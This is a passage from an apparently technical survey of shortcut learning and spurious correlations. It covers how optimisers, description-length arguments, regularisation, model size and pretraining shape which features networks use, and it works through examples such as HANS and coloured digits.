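This protects against a reversed shortcut only if there are enough stable features. With a shortcut of size B and k stable features of size 1, gradient descent withstands the reversal if B² is less than k, and Adam does if B is less than k. Both fail if the dataset has two stable features instead of four. Gradient descent does better than Adam when the large feature is stable and the four small ones are shortcuts that all reverse together, with a margin of +5/13 against Adam's −1/7. The solution Adam converges to spreads the weight over more features, which helps when there are many weak stable features and hurts when there are many weak shortcuts.

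Muon behaves like gradient descent here. The five weights form a matrix with a single row, which has only one singular value, so Muon changes the length of the step but not its direction. The two methods can step in different directions only when the matrix has several singular values.

### How long Adam's limit lasts

In practice ε is positive. When the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator in Adam's rule is nearly constant, so the update is proportional to the averaged gradient. Other researchers had already proved that Adam then converges to the same Euclidean max-margin classifier as gradient descent. Which limit matters for a real training run depends on when the gradients become that small.

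Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated this for learning rates that shrink like t⁻ᵃ, with a between 1/3 and 1. Up to constant factors, the updates turn into gradient steps after

[ln(1/ε)]^(1/(1−a)) steps.

At that point the classifier is still close to the max-norm solution. Moving a fixed part of the way to the Euclidean solution takes about

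(1/ε)^(c/(1−a)) steps,

where c is a positive number that they leave undetermined. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and a = ½, the first expression is about 340 and the second is 10 to the power 16c. The reason for the gap is that the weight vector has a length of about ln(1/ε) when the updates change character, and turning a vector noticeably requires a movement comparable to its length. From then on, however, the total movement grows only with the logarithm of the summed learning rates.

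In the five-feature example, Adam would therefore predict correctly on examples with reversed shortcuts for a very long time and eventually begin to get them wrong, with zero training error throughout. Fan and Szepesvári point out that on other data the late change can improve accuracy instead.

The classifier Adam converges to can also depend on batch size. The max-norm result assumes that each step uses all the training data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier instead. Ordinary training uses batches of intermediate size, so the five-feature result is possible with Adam but not guaranteed in every run.

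### Straight and bent boundaries

A theorem in *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart for networks to the five-feature example. The data have two useful inputs and three clusters of points. The negative examples form one cluster on the left, and the positive examples form two on the right, one high and one low. A straight line based on the horizontal input x₁ separates the classes fairly well. The vertical input x₂ is also informative, since it is near zero for negative examples and far from zero, in either direction, for positive ones. But x₂ is much like the slab features of Shah and colleagues, in that using it requires a boundary that bends around the negative cluster.

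The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with fixed output weights, half positive and half negative. Vasudeva and colleagues assume unlimited data and a loss that decreases linearly with the margin. Under gradient descent with very small steps, every hidden unit turns towards the horizontal axis and the decision boundary is a vertical line, so the network ignores x₂.

Under sign descent, the units with positive output weights end up pointing along (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on where they started. The gradient for x₂ may be smaller than the gradient for x₁, but taking the sign discards the difference. Units with negative output weights move up and down in alternate steps, so their vertical movements cancel and they end up pointing along (−1, 0). In a very wide network, the score near the boundary is then proportional to

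3x₁ + |x₂|

A point at x₁ = −0.1 and x₂ = 0.6 gets a positive score, whereas the straight boundary puts it in the negative class. Under some further conditions on the clusters, the bent boundary has the lower error. In simulations with the ordinary logistic loss and full Adam, it reduced the error on new data from the training distribution by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. For Adam with momentum, the theory covers only a simpler case in which each cluster shrinks to a point.

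The difference can be much larger when a shortcut reverses. In one test, networks had to separate MNIST 0s from 1s and 2s. Every 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green one. On test images with the patch colours swapped, a two-layer network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and one trained with Adam scored 86%. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

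### Adam and SGD on the standard datasets

Vasudeva and colleagues then compared the two optimisers on four standard datasets, including Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy with its standard deviation over four runs.

| Dataset | SGD (%) | Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

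They describe Adam's worst-group accuracy as significantly better, but on the two image datasets the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. On those datasets they also tried several learning rates and weight penalties for Adam, but took SGD's settings from earlier work. The gains on text are large, but on CivilComments the average accuracy over the groups also rose, from 73.0% to 83.7%, so SGD may simply have trained the language model poorly. MultiNLI is better evidence that the model uses different features, because its average rose by less than 2 points.

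The image networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which had already supplied most of the useful features. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the digit-and-photograph images, where the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. A ResNet-18 trained with SGD scored 0.8% on the worst group and one trained with Adam scored 14.2%, so both relied heavily on the digit. Refitting the last layer on balanced groups raised the scores to 71.0% and 84.7%. The network trained with Adam had therefore learned much more about the photographs than its original predictions showed. When the digit agreed with the label 99% of the time, both networks scored close to zero before refitting, and 60.4% (SGD) and 71.4% (Adam) after it.

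### Learning features in turn or together

Most research on Muon has examined how efficiently it trains, but some studies examine the order in which a network learns features. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) studied a linear model with squared loss on classes of unequal size. They proved that gradient descent learns the components of common classes faster than those of rare classes, while simplified Muon learns all components at the same rate until each is fully learned. Both methods eventually reach the same solution, so the proven advantage for rare classes applies to training that stops early.

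In the experiment with coloured digits, colour agreed with the digit 99% of the time and accounted for the strongest components of the images, while shape appeared in weaker ones. Muon improved on the minority images earlier than two methods that used the same momentum, one of which normalised the whole step while the other took its sign. On the digit-and-photograph images, Muon beat SGD throughout training, and Adam eventually caught up with Muon. After extensive tuning of every optimiser, Muon also had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on CelebA and MultiNLI. Adam was about as good as Muon on CelebA and better on MultiNLI. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss had a stronger balancing effect than Muon, but it requires knowing the groups.

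Muon's main attraction is speed, and DeepSeek used it to train its language model DeepSeek-V4. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue that this speed comes with a drawback. They analyse a network of two linear layers that starts from very small weights. The relation between inputs and labels splits into independent components, each with a strength s. Let σ be the amount of a component that the network has learned so far, which is the product of one weight a in each layer.

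1. Under gradient descent, each layer's weight grows at the rate a·(s − σ), because the gradient for one layer is proportional to the weight in the other. With equal weights, σ = a², and so dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ). Growth is exponential at first, at a rate proportional to s. The time needed to learn the component is therefore proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting value.
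2. Under simplified Muon, each layer's weight grows at the rate 1 until σ reaches s. That gives a = t and σ = t², so learning takes a time of √s.

Take two components with strengths 4 and 1. If gradient descent starts both at 0.001, the formulas give these values:

| Time | Gradient descent, s = 4 | Gradient descent, s = 1 | Simplified Muon, s = 4 | Simplified Muon, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
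| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |

At time 2, gradient descent has learned the strong component completely and 5% of the weak one. Simplified Muon has finished the weak component by time 1, when the strong one is only a quarter complete. (A unit of time means something different for each method, so only the order within a method is informative.)

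Both methods eventually learn both components in this linear network. In a non-linear classifier, the order can have lasting effects because learning one feature early can shrink the gradient for learning another later, as in gradient starvation. Learning the strongest component first is harmful if that component is the shortcut, but it delays learning the shortcut if the strongest component is the stable feature.

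### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional network on MNIST. They added one bright pixel to every training image, and its position alone was enough to identify the digit. One test set contained ordinary digits without the pixel. Another placed the pixel in the position for a neighbouring digit, so the shape and the pixel indicated different digits.

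With the pixel at its standard brightness, the SGD network relied on the digit alone for much longer than the Muon network. At the end of training, the SGD network classified conflicting images by the digit more often than by the pixel, and the Muon network did the opposite. The SGD network showed no sign of switching when trained ten times as long. Linear classifiers fitted to the last hidden layer of either network recovered both features perfectly, so the choice of optimiser affected how strongly the network used each feature, not whether it learned them.

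On digits without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel in the training images was dim, but a lower one when it was bright. According to the linear theory, the digit is the stronger component in the first case and the pixel in the second. Adam also did worse than SGD at the standard brightness, and the pattern was the same when only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel.

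This fits the five-feature example, in which swapping the shortcut and stable features also swapped which optimiser did better. It also limits what we can conclude from the comparisons on MultiNLI and coloured digits, where the shortcut was probably the stronger feature. The brightness comparison has a practical weakness, because it uses each network's *peak* accuracy on digits without the pixel. Stopping training at that peak requires test images with the shortcut already removed.

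### Shared structure and memorised pairs

The simplified Muon failed on a routing task with no visible shortcut. The task has seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels. The correct output for a number is the same in every channel. Each source has its own encoder, each channel has its own decoder, and all of them share a hidden layer. Training covers only two channels for each source, or 14 of the 49 source-channel combinations.

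Both SGD and simplified Muon reduced the training loss to zero. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the 35 combinations left out of training, so it had found a common representation of the four numbers. The network trained with simplified Muon had memorised the training combinations and did poorly on the rest.

The explanation again involves growth rates. A representation shared by many combinations receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than representations that serve a single combination, and it reduces the loss before they develop. Simplified Muon makes all these representations grow at the same speed, which removes the shared one's advantage.

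Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a small transformer. They trained it to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The SGD network could also count in steps of −2, which it had not seen in training, while the Muon and Adam networks could not. But the SGD network lost this ability when they changed the loss to cross-entropy, normalised the layers or added the usual non-linear layers between the attention layers. So the result is weak evidence about real language models. SGD also trains large transformers poorly, so in practice the choice for language models is mostly between Adam and Muon.

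### Corrupted inputs

Ruan and colleagues trained two image networks on ImageNet and two language models, with 124 and 354 million parameters, on web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser, then tested the image networks on images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts, and the language models on text with typing errors such as missing or swapped letters. They report that Muon had the best average result on these damaged inputs for all four models, although SGD was slightly better on blur and digital artefacts for the ResNet-18.

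Muon's networks also separated the right answer from the closest wrong answer by a wider margin in most layers. In the last layer of the image transformer, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. Muon's features were also more varied and transferred better to new tasks. Ruan and colleagues prove a matching result for a one-layer classifier whose inputs combine a feature shared by related classes with one specific to each class. At the same training loss, Muon has a larger average margin than Adam, and also a larger one than gradient descent except when the loss is extremely small.

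This is consistent with the digit-and-pixel experiment, because damaging an input tests something different from reversing a shortcut. Noise or a typing error weakens the evidence in the input, usually without pointing consistently to a wrong answer. A model that combines many features can do well on such inputs even if some are shortcuts. Reversing a shortcut leaves the input clear but makes one feature point to the wrong label every time.

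The five-feature example shows that the two tests can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. With independent normal noise of standard deviation 2 added to each input, and the shortcut's relation to the label unchanged, gradient descent's solution misclassifies 3.6% of examples and the equal weights misclassify 5.9%. Gradient descent's solution does better because it has the largest Euclidean margin, which gives the best protection against equal noise in every input. However, it is also the one of the two that misclassifies every example when the shortcut reverses.

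### Learning rate and sharpness-aware minimisation

The settings of a single optimiser can also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates make models both more robust to spurious correlations and more compressible. It cites earlier work in which the loss became more sharply curved along the directions that represent shortcut features, until gradient descent reduced the weight of those features. The effect did not appear with infinitesimally small steps, which makes the learning rate a plausible cause. Puli and colleagues had instead attributed the benefit of some learning rates on CelebA to smaller margins.

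*Sharpness-aware minimisation* takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Its inventors wanted to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) report in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that the method also suppresses features the network has already learned well, which leaves more opportunity to learn the others. They found better features on CelebA, Waterbirds, images that join digits to photographs, and DomainBed, a collection of tests with several environments. Unlike Muon, which gives all directions in a weight matrix the same speed from the start, sharpness-aware minimisation holds a feature back only after the network has learned it.

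## Coloured digits with a watermark, where the amount of data changes the feature used

More training data from the same source can change which feature a network uses, even if the network, the optimiser and the correlations in the data stay the same. Marty and colleagues explain this by treating learning as compression. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe than a simple one, but it may save bits in encoding each label it helps to predict. The total saving grows with the number of labels, so it can exceed the extra bits needed to describe the rule in a large dataset even if it doesn't in a small one.

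### Bits for the rule and bits for the labels

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender has to transmit the N labels. The sender first transmits a rule p that assigns probabilities to labels, then uses it to encode the labels. A label to which the rule gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for q = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for q = 0.9. With L(p) for the number of bits that describe the rule, the total is

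L(p) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects the rule with the smallest total. The sum on the right is the usual cross-entropy loss, measured in bits. ERM with this loss minimises only the sum, so L(p) represents an inductive bias that must come from the network or the optimiser.

Averaged over possible datasets, the total is L(p) + N·(H + D(p)). Here H is the randomness in each label that no rule can predict, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per label that p needs compared with the true probabilities. H is the same for every rule. A complex rule B therefore gives a shorter total than a simple rule A once

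N > [L(B) − L(A)] / [D(A) − D(B)]

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. The third rule uses marks that differ between environments to determine what the shortcut means in each one.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits per label | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 20,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 10,100 | 50,100 |
| Stable feature | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,100 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
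| Environment marks | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The stable rule overtakes the shortcut at N = 1,900/0.4 = 4,750, and the rule that reads the marks overtakes the stable rule at N = 8,000/0.1 = 80,000. The stable rule gives the shortest total only between these sizes. More data therefore helps when there are fewer than 4,750 examples, but does harm beyond 80,000 because the marks may be missing or mean something else in a new environment. If the stable rule took more than 8,020 bits to describe, there would be no such range, and the preferred rule would change directly from the shortcut to the one that reads the marks.

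### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test this account, Marty and colleagues added a third feature to Colored MNIST. Their images come from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, and each belongs to one of two environments.

1. The label depends on the digit as in Colored MNIST, but the share of flipped labels is adjustable.
2. In one environment, images with final label 0 are green and the others red. In the other environment the colours are reversed.
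3. The last column of pixels holds a watermark, a random pattern of 32 bits. Each environment has its own bank of K patterns.

Colour alone is useful only if one environment is more common than the other. The watermark alone carries no information about the label, but it identifies the environment, and environment and colour together determine the label. A network has to memorise 2K patterns to use the watermark, so K sets the complexity of the rule that combines watermark and colour.

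The two main experiments correspond to the two thresholds in the invented example. The accuracies in the table follow from the settings.

| | Colour against shape | Shape against watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the two environments | 75% and 25% | 50% each |
| Flipped labels | None | 15% |
| Watermark patterns per environment | No watermark | 50 |
| Accuracy from colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy from shape alone | 100% | 85% |
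| Accuracy from colour and watermark | – | 100% |

In the first experiment, unlike in the original Colored MNIST, the shortcut predicts the label less accurately than shape does, so with enough data the network should stop using it. In the second experiment, the lowest-risk rule is the unstable one, and only its complexity keeps the network from learning it.

### Measuring the length of a rule

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network directly, so Marty and colleagues estimated it by *prequential coding*. The sender and receiver agree on a training algorithm instead of transmitting a rule. After each label, both retrain the network on everything sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next label. Early labels take many bits because the network has learned little. The description length of the final network is approximately the total number of bits sent minus the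 number that network would need to encode the same labels.

For instance, suppose encoding each label takes 1 bit for the first 100 examples, 0.5 for the next 400 and 0.1 after that. The estimated length of the rule is 0.9 × 100 + 0.4 × 400 = 250 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, the result depends on the learning algorithm but involves no separate penalty for complexity. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) had already used description length to compare shortcuts with target features. Across its tasks, the shortcut's length ranged from about a fifth of the target feature's length to more than five times that length.

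Marty and colleagues measured each feature separately by shuffling all the others among the training images. They retrained from scratch only at a series of increasing dataset sizes, because retraining after every label would take too long. They also counted partly trained networks as candidate rules, because a network can use a rough version of a digit's shape before it learns the details.

They then trained ordinary networks by ERM, with all the features present, on datasets of many sizes. As in Shah and colleagues' randomisation test, they shuffled one feature among the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. The observed transition is the dataset size at which one feature's drop overtakes the other's.

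The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which transitions occurred were close, with a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. Making colour less reliable led the networks to stop using it sooner. Flipping more labels made them switch from shape to the watermark sooner, while a larger bank of patterns delayed that switch. In the second experiment, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell, as the theory predicts.

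The switch was less abrupt than in the theory, which assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features. Real networks combined old and new features for a while. The evidence comes from one type of small network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on one family of artificial images.

Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of data can act as regularisation. Choosing the limit would be difficult in practice, because it requires knowing which features are stable and measuring how complex each one is.

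### Are trained networks optimal compressors?

The theory treats a network as if it found the rule with the shortest total description. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested whether training finds such a rule. Their task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, has a very short solution. They converted a small program for the task into the weights of a transformer, then compared it with transformers trained from random weights, either on the usual loss or on a loss that also penalised description length.

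| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the model | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Usual loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| From the program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The new objective favoured the short solution, but the optimiser did not find it. The same thing happened with a much smaller network on a simpler task. Trained networks are therefore not optimal compressors in general, even when their objective rewards compression.

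This does not refute Marty and colleagues, because their L(p) depends on how quickly a particular kind of network learns a feature, and a rule can be a short program and still have a high L(p). Their experiments support the narrower claim that the speed at which a network learns each feature in isolation predicts which one it will use when all are present. That prediction is still useful, but making it requires training a network on the features.

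Prequential coding also does not obviously measure the length of a *model*, since every transmitted bit encodes a label rather than a weight. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives this interpretation a firmer basis. It considers a code that uses short descriptions for the weights that a training algorithm produces often, given the same inputs. For deterministic training, the paper proves that the average excess code length is an upper bound on the average length of the trained weights in this code. The excess also includes the extra bits due to imperfect predictions along the way.

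The proof requires the final network to fit the training labels well without its weights almost uniquely identifying those labels, so it can fail for networks that underfit or memorise heavily. In tests on CIFAR-100 photographs, three severely underfitted networks had a negative excess, which cannot be a bound on any length.

### A penalty on large weights

Ridge regularisation penalises large weights by adding λ times their squared norm to the loss, much as description length penalises complicated rules. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) calculates how this penalty affects reliance on a shortcut. In the paper's model, each input has a core part and a shortcut part, and the label is a linear function of the core part plus noise. The shortcut is correlated with the core part but adds no information about the label.

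Without a penalty, and with more examples than weights, least squares puts no weight on the shortcut on average. A small case shows what a penalty changes. Let the core and shortcut each be a single number with variance 1, let α be the correlation between them, and let the label be the core number plus noise. With unlimited data, the weights w₁ on the core and w₂ on the shortcut satisfy

(1 + λ)·w₁ + α·w₂ = 1,
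α·w₁ + (1 + λ)·w₂ = α,

which gives w₂ = αλ / [(1 + λ)² − α²]. This is zero only if λ or α is zero. Two correlated features can share the work of prediction with a smaller squared norm than one feature needs alone, so the penalty moves some weight to the shortcut.

Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance by replacing the core part of an input with the core part of an unrelated example, then computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. In the small case this covariance equals α·w₂, and the table uses α = 0.8.

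| λ | Core weight w₁ | Shortcut weight w₂ | Ratio w₂/w₁ | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

Reliance on the shortcut rises with λ, peaks at λ = 0.6 and then falls, but only because a strong penalty shrinks every output. The shortcut's weight keeps growing relative to the core feature's. A classifier's decision depends only on the sign of the score, so this ratio is a better guide to its errors than reliance is.

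With limited, noisy data, a moderate penalty usually lowers the test loss because it stops the weights from fitting the noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the core inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and there is enough data per input, the λ with the lowest loss on the training distribution lies in the range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still rising. Someone who tunes λ on ordinary validation data will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut, even though the shortcut adds nothing once the core is known.

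How much the model uses the shortcut also depends on the shortcut's simplicity, here meaning how strongly its variation is concentrated in a few directions. In photographs of boats and trucks, partly whitening the background reduced the model's reliance on the background, much as whitening helped Holstege and colleagues' linear probes.

### What over-parameterisation adds

A very wide network can behave as if it had such a penalty even when λ is zero. Bombari and Mondelli show this for a *random features* model, which has a hidden layer with fixed random weights and trains only the output weights. Let d be the number of inputs in each part, n the number of examples and p the number of hidden units. When p is much larger than n, the model's predictions approach those of linear regression with the penalty

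λ̃ = (2d/μ₁²) · (μ̃²/n + λ/p),

where μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the activation function. With λ = 0, the first term remains. It shrinks as n grows, so in this model, as in the compression account, more data weakens the preference for the shortcut. It doesn't depend on p, so once the hidden layer is wide enough, widening it further makes no difference.

In a simulation with 2,000 examples and d = 400, the model clearly relied on the shortcut when it used tanh, a standard activation function, which produced an effective penalty of about 0.05, but hardly relied on it with an almost linear function, which produced a penalty of about 0.005. Fully trained two-layer networks also relied on the shortcut with almost no explicit penalty, on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks.

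### Larger models and minority groups

An earlier and better-known result about model size comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020). In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, they trained models with *reweighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data. They increased model size by widening an image network for CelebA and by adding random features to a logistic regression for Waterbirds and simulated data. The larger models had a lower average error but a higher error on the worst group.

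| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model (%) | Worst-group error, models with zero training error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | Over 60 for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5 | About 55 |

A small model cannot memorise the minority, and reweighting increases the loss from errors on it, so the model has to use the stable feature. Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large model, which can memorise, tends to learn whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorise. With a clean shortcut, it has to memorise only the minority, while with a noisy stable feature it has to memorise a fixed share of the whole dataset. In the linear version of their model, as in Puli and colleagues' task, the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the minority is small enough.

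Under either rule, the number of examples to memorise grows in proportion to the dataset, so more data with the same mixture of groups need not change the preference. That differs from the first watermark experiment, where the stable feature was the better predictor. In this simulation, the stable feature alone can predict at most 84% of labels and the shortcut about 90%, so relying on the shortcut also gives lower ordinary training risk, as in Colored MNIST. This helps explain why plain ERM did badly on the worst group at every model size.

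Reweighting, like repeating examples, leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, but discarding majority examples until the groups are equal can change it. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by discarding examples, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. A large model trained on only 3.4% of the CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained with reweighting on all of them.

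Later experiments limited the finding further. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues trained image and language networks of many sizes by plain ERM. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained networks did consistently better on that group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while size made little difference to networks trained from scratch.

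*Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2021) showed that, with a correction after training, larger models can improve both average and worst-group performance. The correction either refits the last layer or moves the decision threshold, so the large models' hidden layers had not lost the information they needed.

Pham and colleagues' results may have been too pessimistic, because they did not balance the classes. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 to 101 million weights. With suitable class balancing, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12% when the models fitted all the training data and by up to 40% when they did not. Without class balancing, or with an unsuitable kind, increasing model size either had no effect on worst-group accuracy or lowered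 it.

The suitable kind of class balancing depends on the groups. Discarding examples from the larger class helped on CelebA, but on Waterbirds it removed many of the scarce landbirds on water. Repeating examples from the smaller class worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training runs, probably because the networks overfitted the few repeated minority examples.

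Pretraining may matter more than size. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains part of the description of a complex feature, so it needs fewer examples to make that feature worth using. This would fit the benchmark results in *Change is Hard* (2023). Of the factors compared there, the choice of pretraining dataset had by far the largest effect on worst-group accuracy, and larger pretraining datasets gave better results.

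Size alone also does not remove correlations learned from the fine-tuning data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared the Tülu 3 language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, which share their supervised fine-tuning data. In one case, the phrase "Write a Python function" led the models to leave out their usual introductory sentence before the code. All three models had learned such correlations, though these affected the smallest model most consistently.

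## Language models that score alike and follow different rules

Copies of one language model that differ only in their random seed can have the same accuracy on a standard test and still treat simple changes of word order quite differently. The best-known example comes from *natural language inference*, where a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot and the cook" entails "The nurse thanked the cook". Most of the early work used MultiNLI (MNLI), whose training set has 392,702 sentence pairs.

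### Word overlap as a shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models learn from MNLI to predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They found 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs to which it applies. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. These pairs are weak evidence against the rule, because a model can handle them with a second shortcut that predicts contradiction in such cases.

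To test for the overlap rule, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The hypothesis reuses words of the premise in every pair, but the premise entails it in only half of them. The other half covers three versions of the shortcut:

- *Lexical overlap:* "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not entail "The pilot thanked the nurse".
- *Subsequence:* "The nurse near the pilot smiled" does not entail "The pilot smiled", although those words stand next to each other in the premise.
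- *Constituent:* "If the pilot slept, the nurse left" does not entail "The pilot slept", although that is a complete clause of the premise.

BERT, an early pretrained transformer, scored 84% on the standard MNLI test after being fine-tuned on MNLI. It scored at least 95% on each type of HANS pair with entailment, but only between 4% and 16% on the pairs without entailment, where guessing would give 50%. People also find the sentences somewhat hard, but crowd workers were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, with 75% correct on those with entailment and 77% on those without.

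### One hundred runs of the same training

A single run can't show whether BERT's failure was typical. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) therefore fine-tuned BERT 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The runs used the same pretrained weights, data and settings, and differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest of 100 runs (%) | Average (%) | Highest (%) |
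|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, overlap with entailment | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| HANS, overlap without entailment | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – passive premise, active hypothesis | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS, subsequence without entailment | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent without entailment | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On MNLI, the runs had similar overall scores, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the test pairs on average. But on the swapped sentences, one run applied the overlap rule every time, while another got two thirds right.

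McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that the optimiser is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences in training determine where it ends up. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They grouped the 100 networks by loss basin, so that networks in the same group are connected by a path through weight space along which the loss stays low. These groups almost matched the split between networks that handled overlap fairly well and networks that failed.

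*UNMASK* (2026) reports the same instability in a replication. BERT averaged 9.5% on the overlap pairs without entailment, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over three seeds. Among the shortcut-removal methods that preserved accuracy on entailment, the best raised the average to 55.5%, but the standard deviation was 18.5 points. With this much variation, one run per method would be very weak evidence about which method is better.

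### Why the standard test cannot separate them

Following the overlap rule barely lowers a network's accuracy on MNLI. The 261 training pairs that contradict the rule make up 0.07% of the training set. If such pairs are equally common among the 9,815 test pairs, there are six or seven of them, and a network that gets them all wrong loses 0.07 percentage points. The sampling error of an 84% score on the full test set is about 0.4 points, so ranking the 100 runs by standard accuracy could not reliably identify the ones that use word order.

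In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors with about the same risk on the training distribution. A held-out test from that distribution only estimates this risk, so it can't tell those predictors apart, even if they behave very differently under other conditions. Finding the differences takes a *stress test*, which checks whether a predictor meets a specific requirement, for example by comparing accuracy between subgroups, shifting the distribution, or changing one property of an input to see whether the output changes. HANS is a stress test of whether a model uses sentence structure.

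D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from *structural* failure, in which the predictor with the lowest training risk has to use the shortcut, as on the coloured digits. Structural failure should give identically trained models the same defect, whereas underspecification makes the models vary. The team found such variation between training runs in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

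By this criterion, the swapped sentences are a clear case of underspecification. The passive sentences are harder to classify because all 100 runs failed on them. Uniform failure does not prove a structural conflict. All four image networks given digits joined to photographs relied on the digit, although the photograph determined the label just as well. The meaning of a passive sentence also determines the right answer, so an inductive bias shared by all 100 runs is the more likely explanation for their failure. D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice among equally good predictors as arbitrary, which fits the swapped sentences better than the passive ones.

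### What pretraining changes

The 100 runs all started from the same pretrained model. A model with two weights shows how a starting point can act as an inductive bias. Suppose a stable feature and a shortcut both equal the label on every fine-tuning example, and the score is w₁ times the first plus w₂ times the second. With squared loss, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their sum moves to 1 while their difference keeps its pretrained value.

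| Weights before fine-tuning | Weights after fine-tuning | Margin when the shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 |
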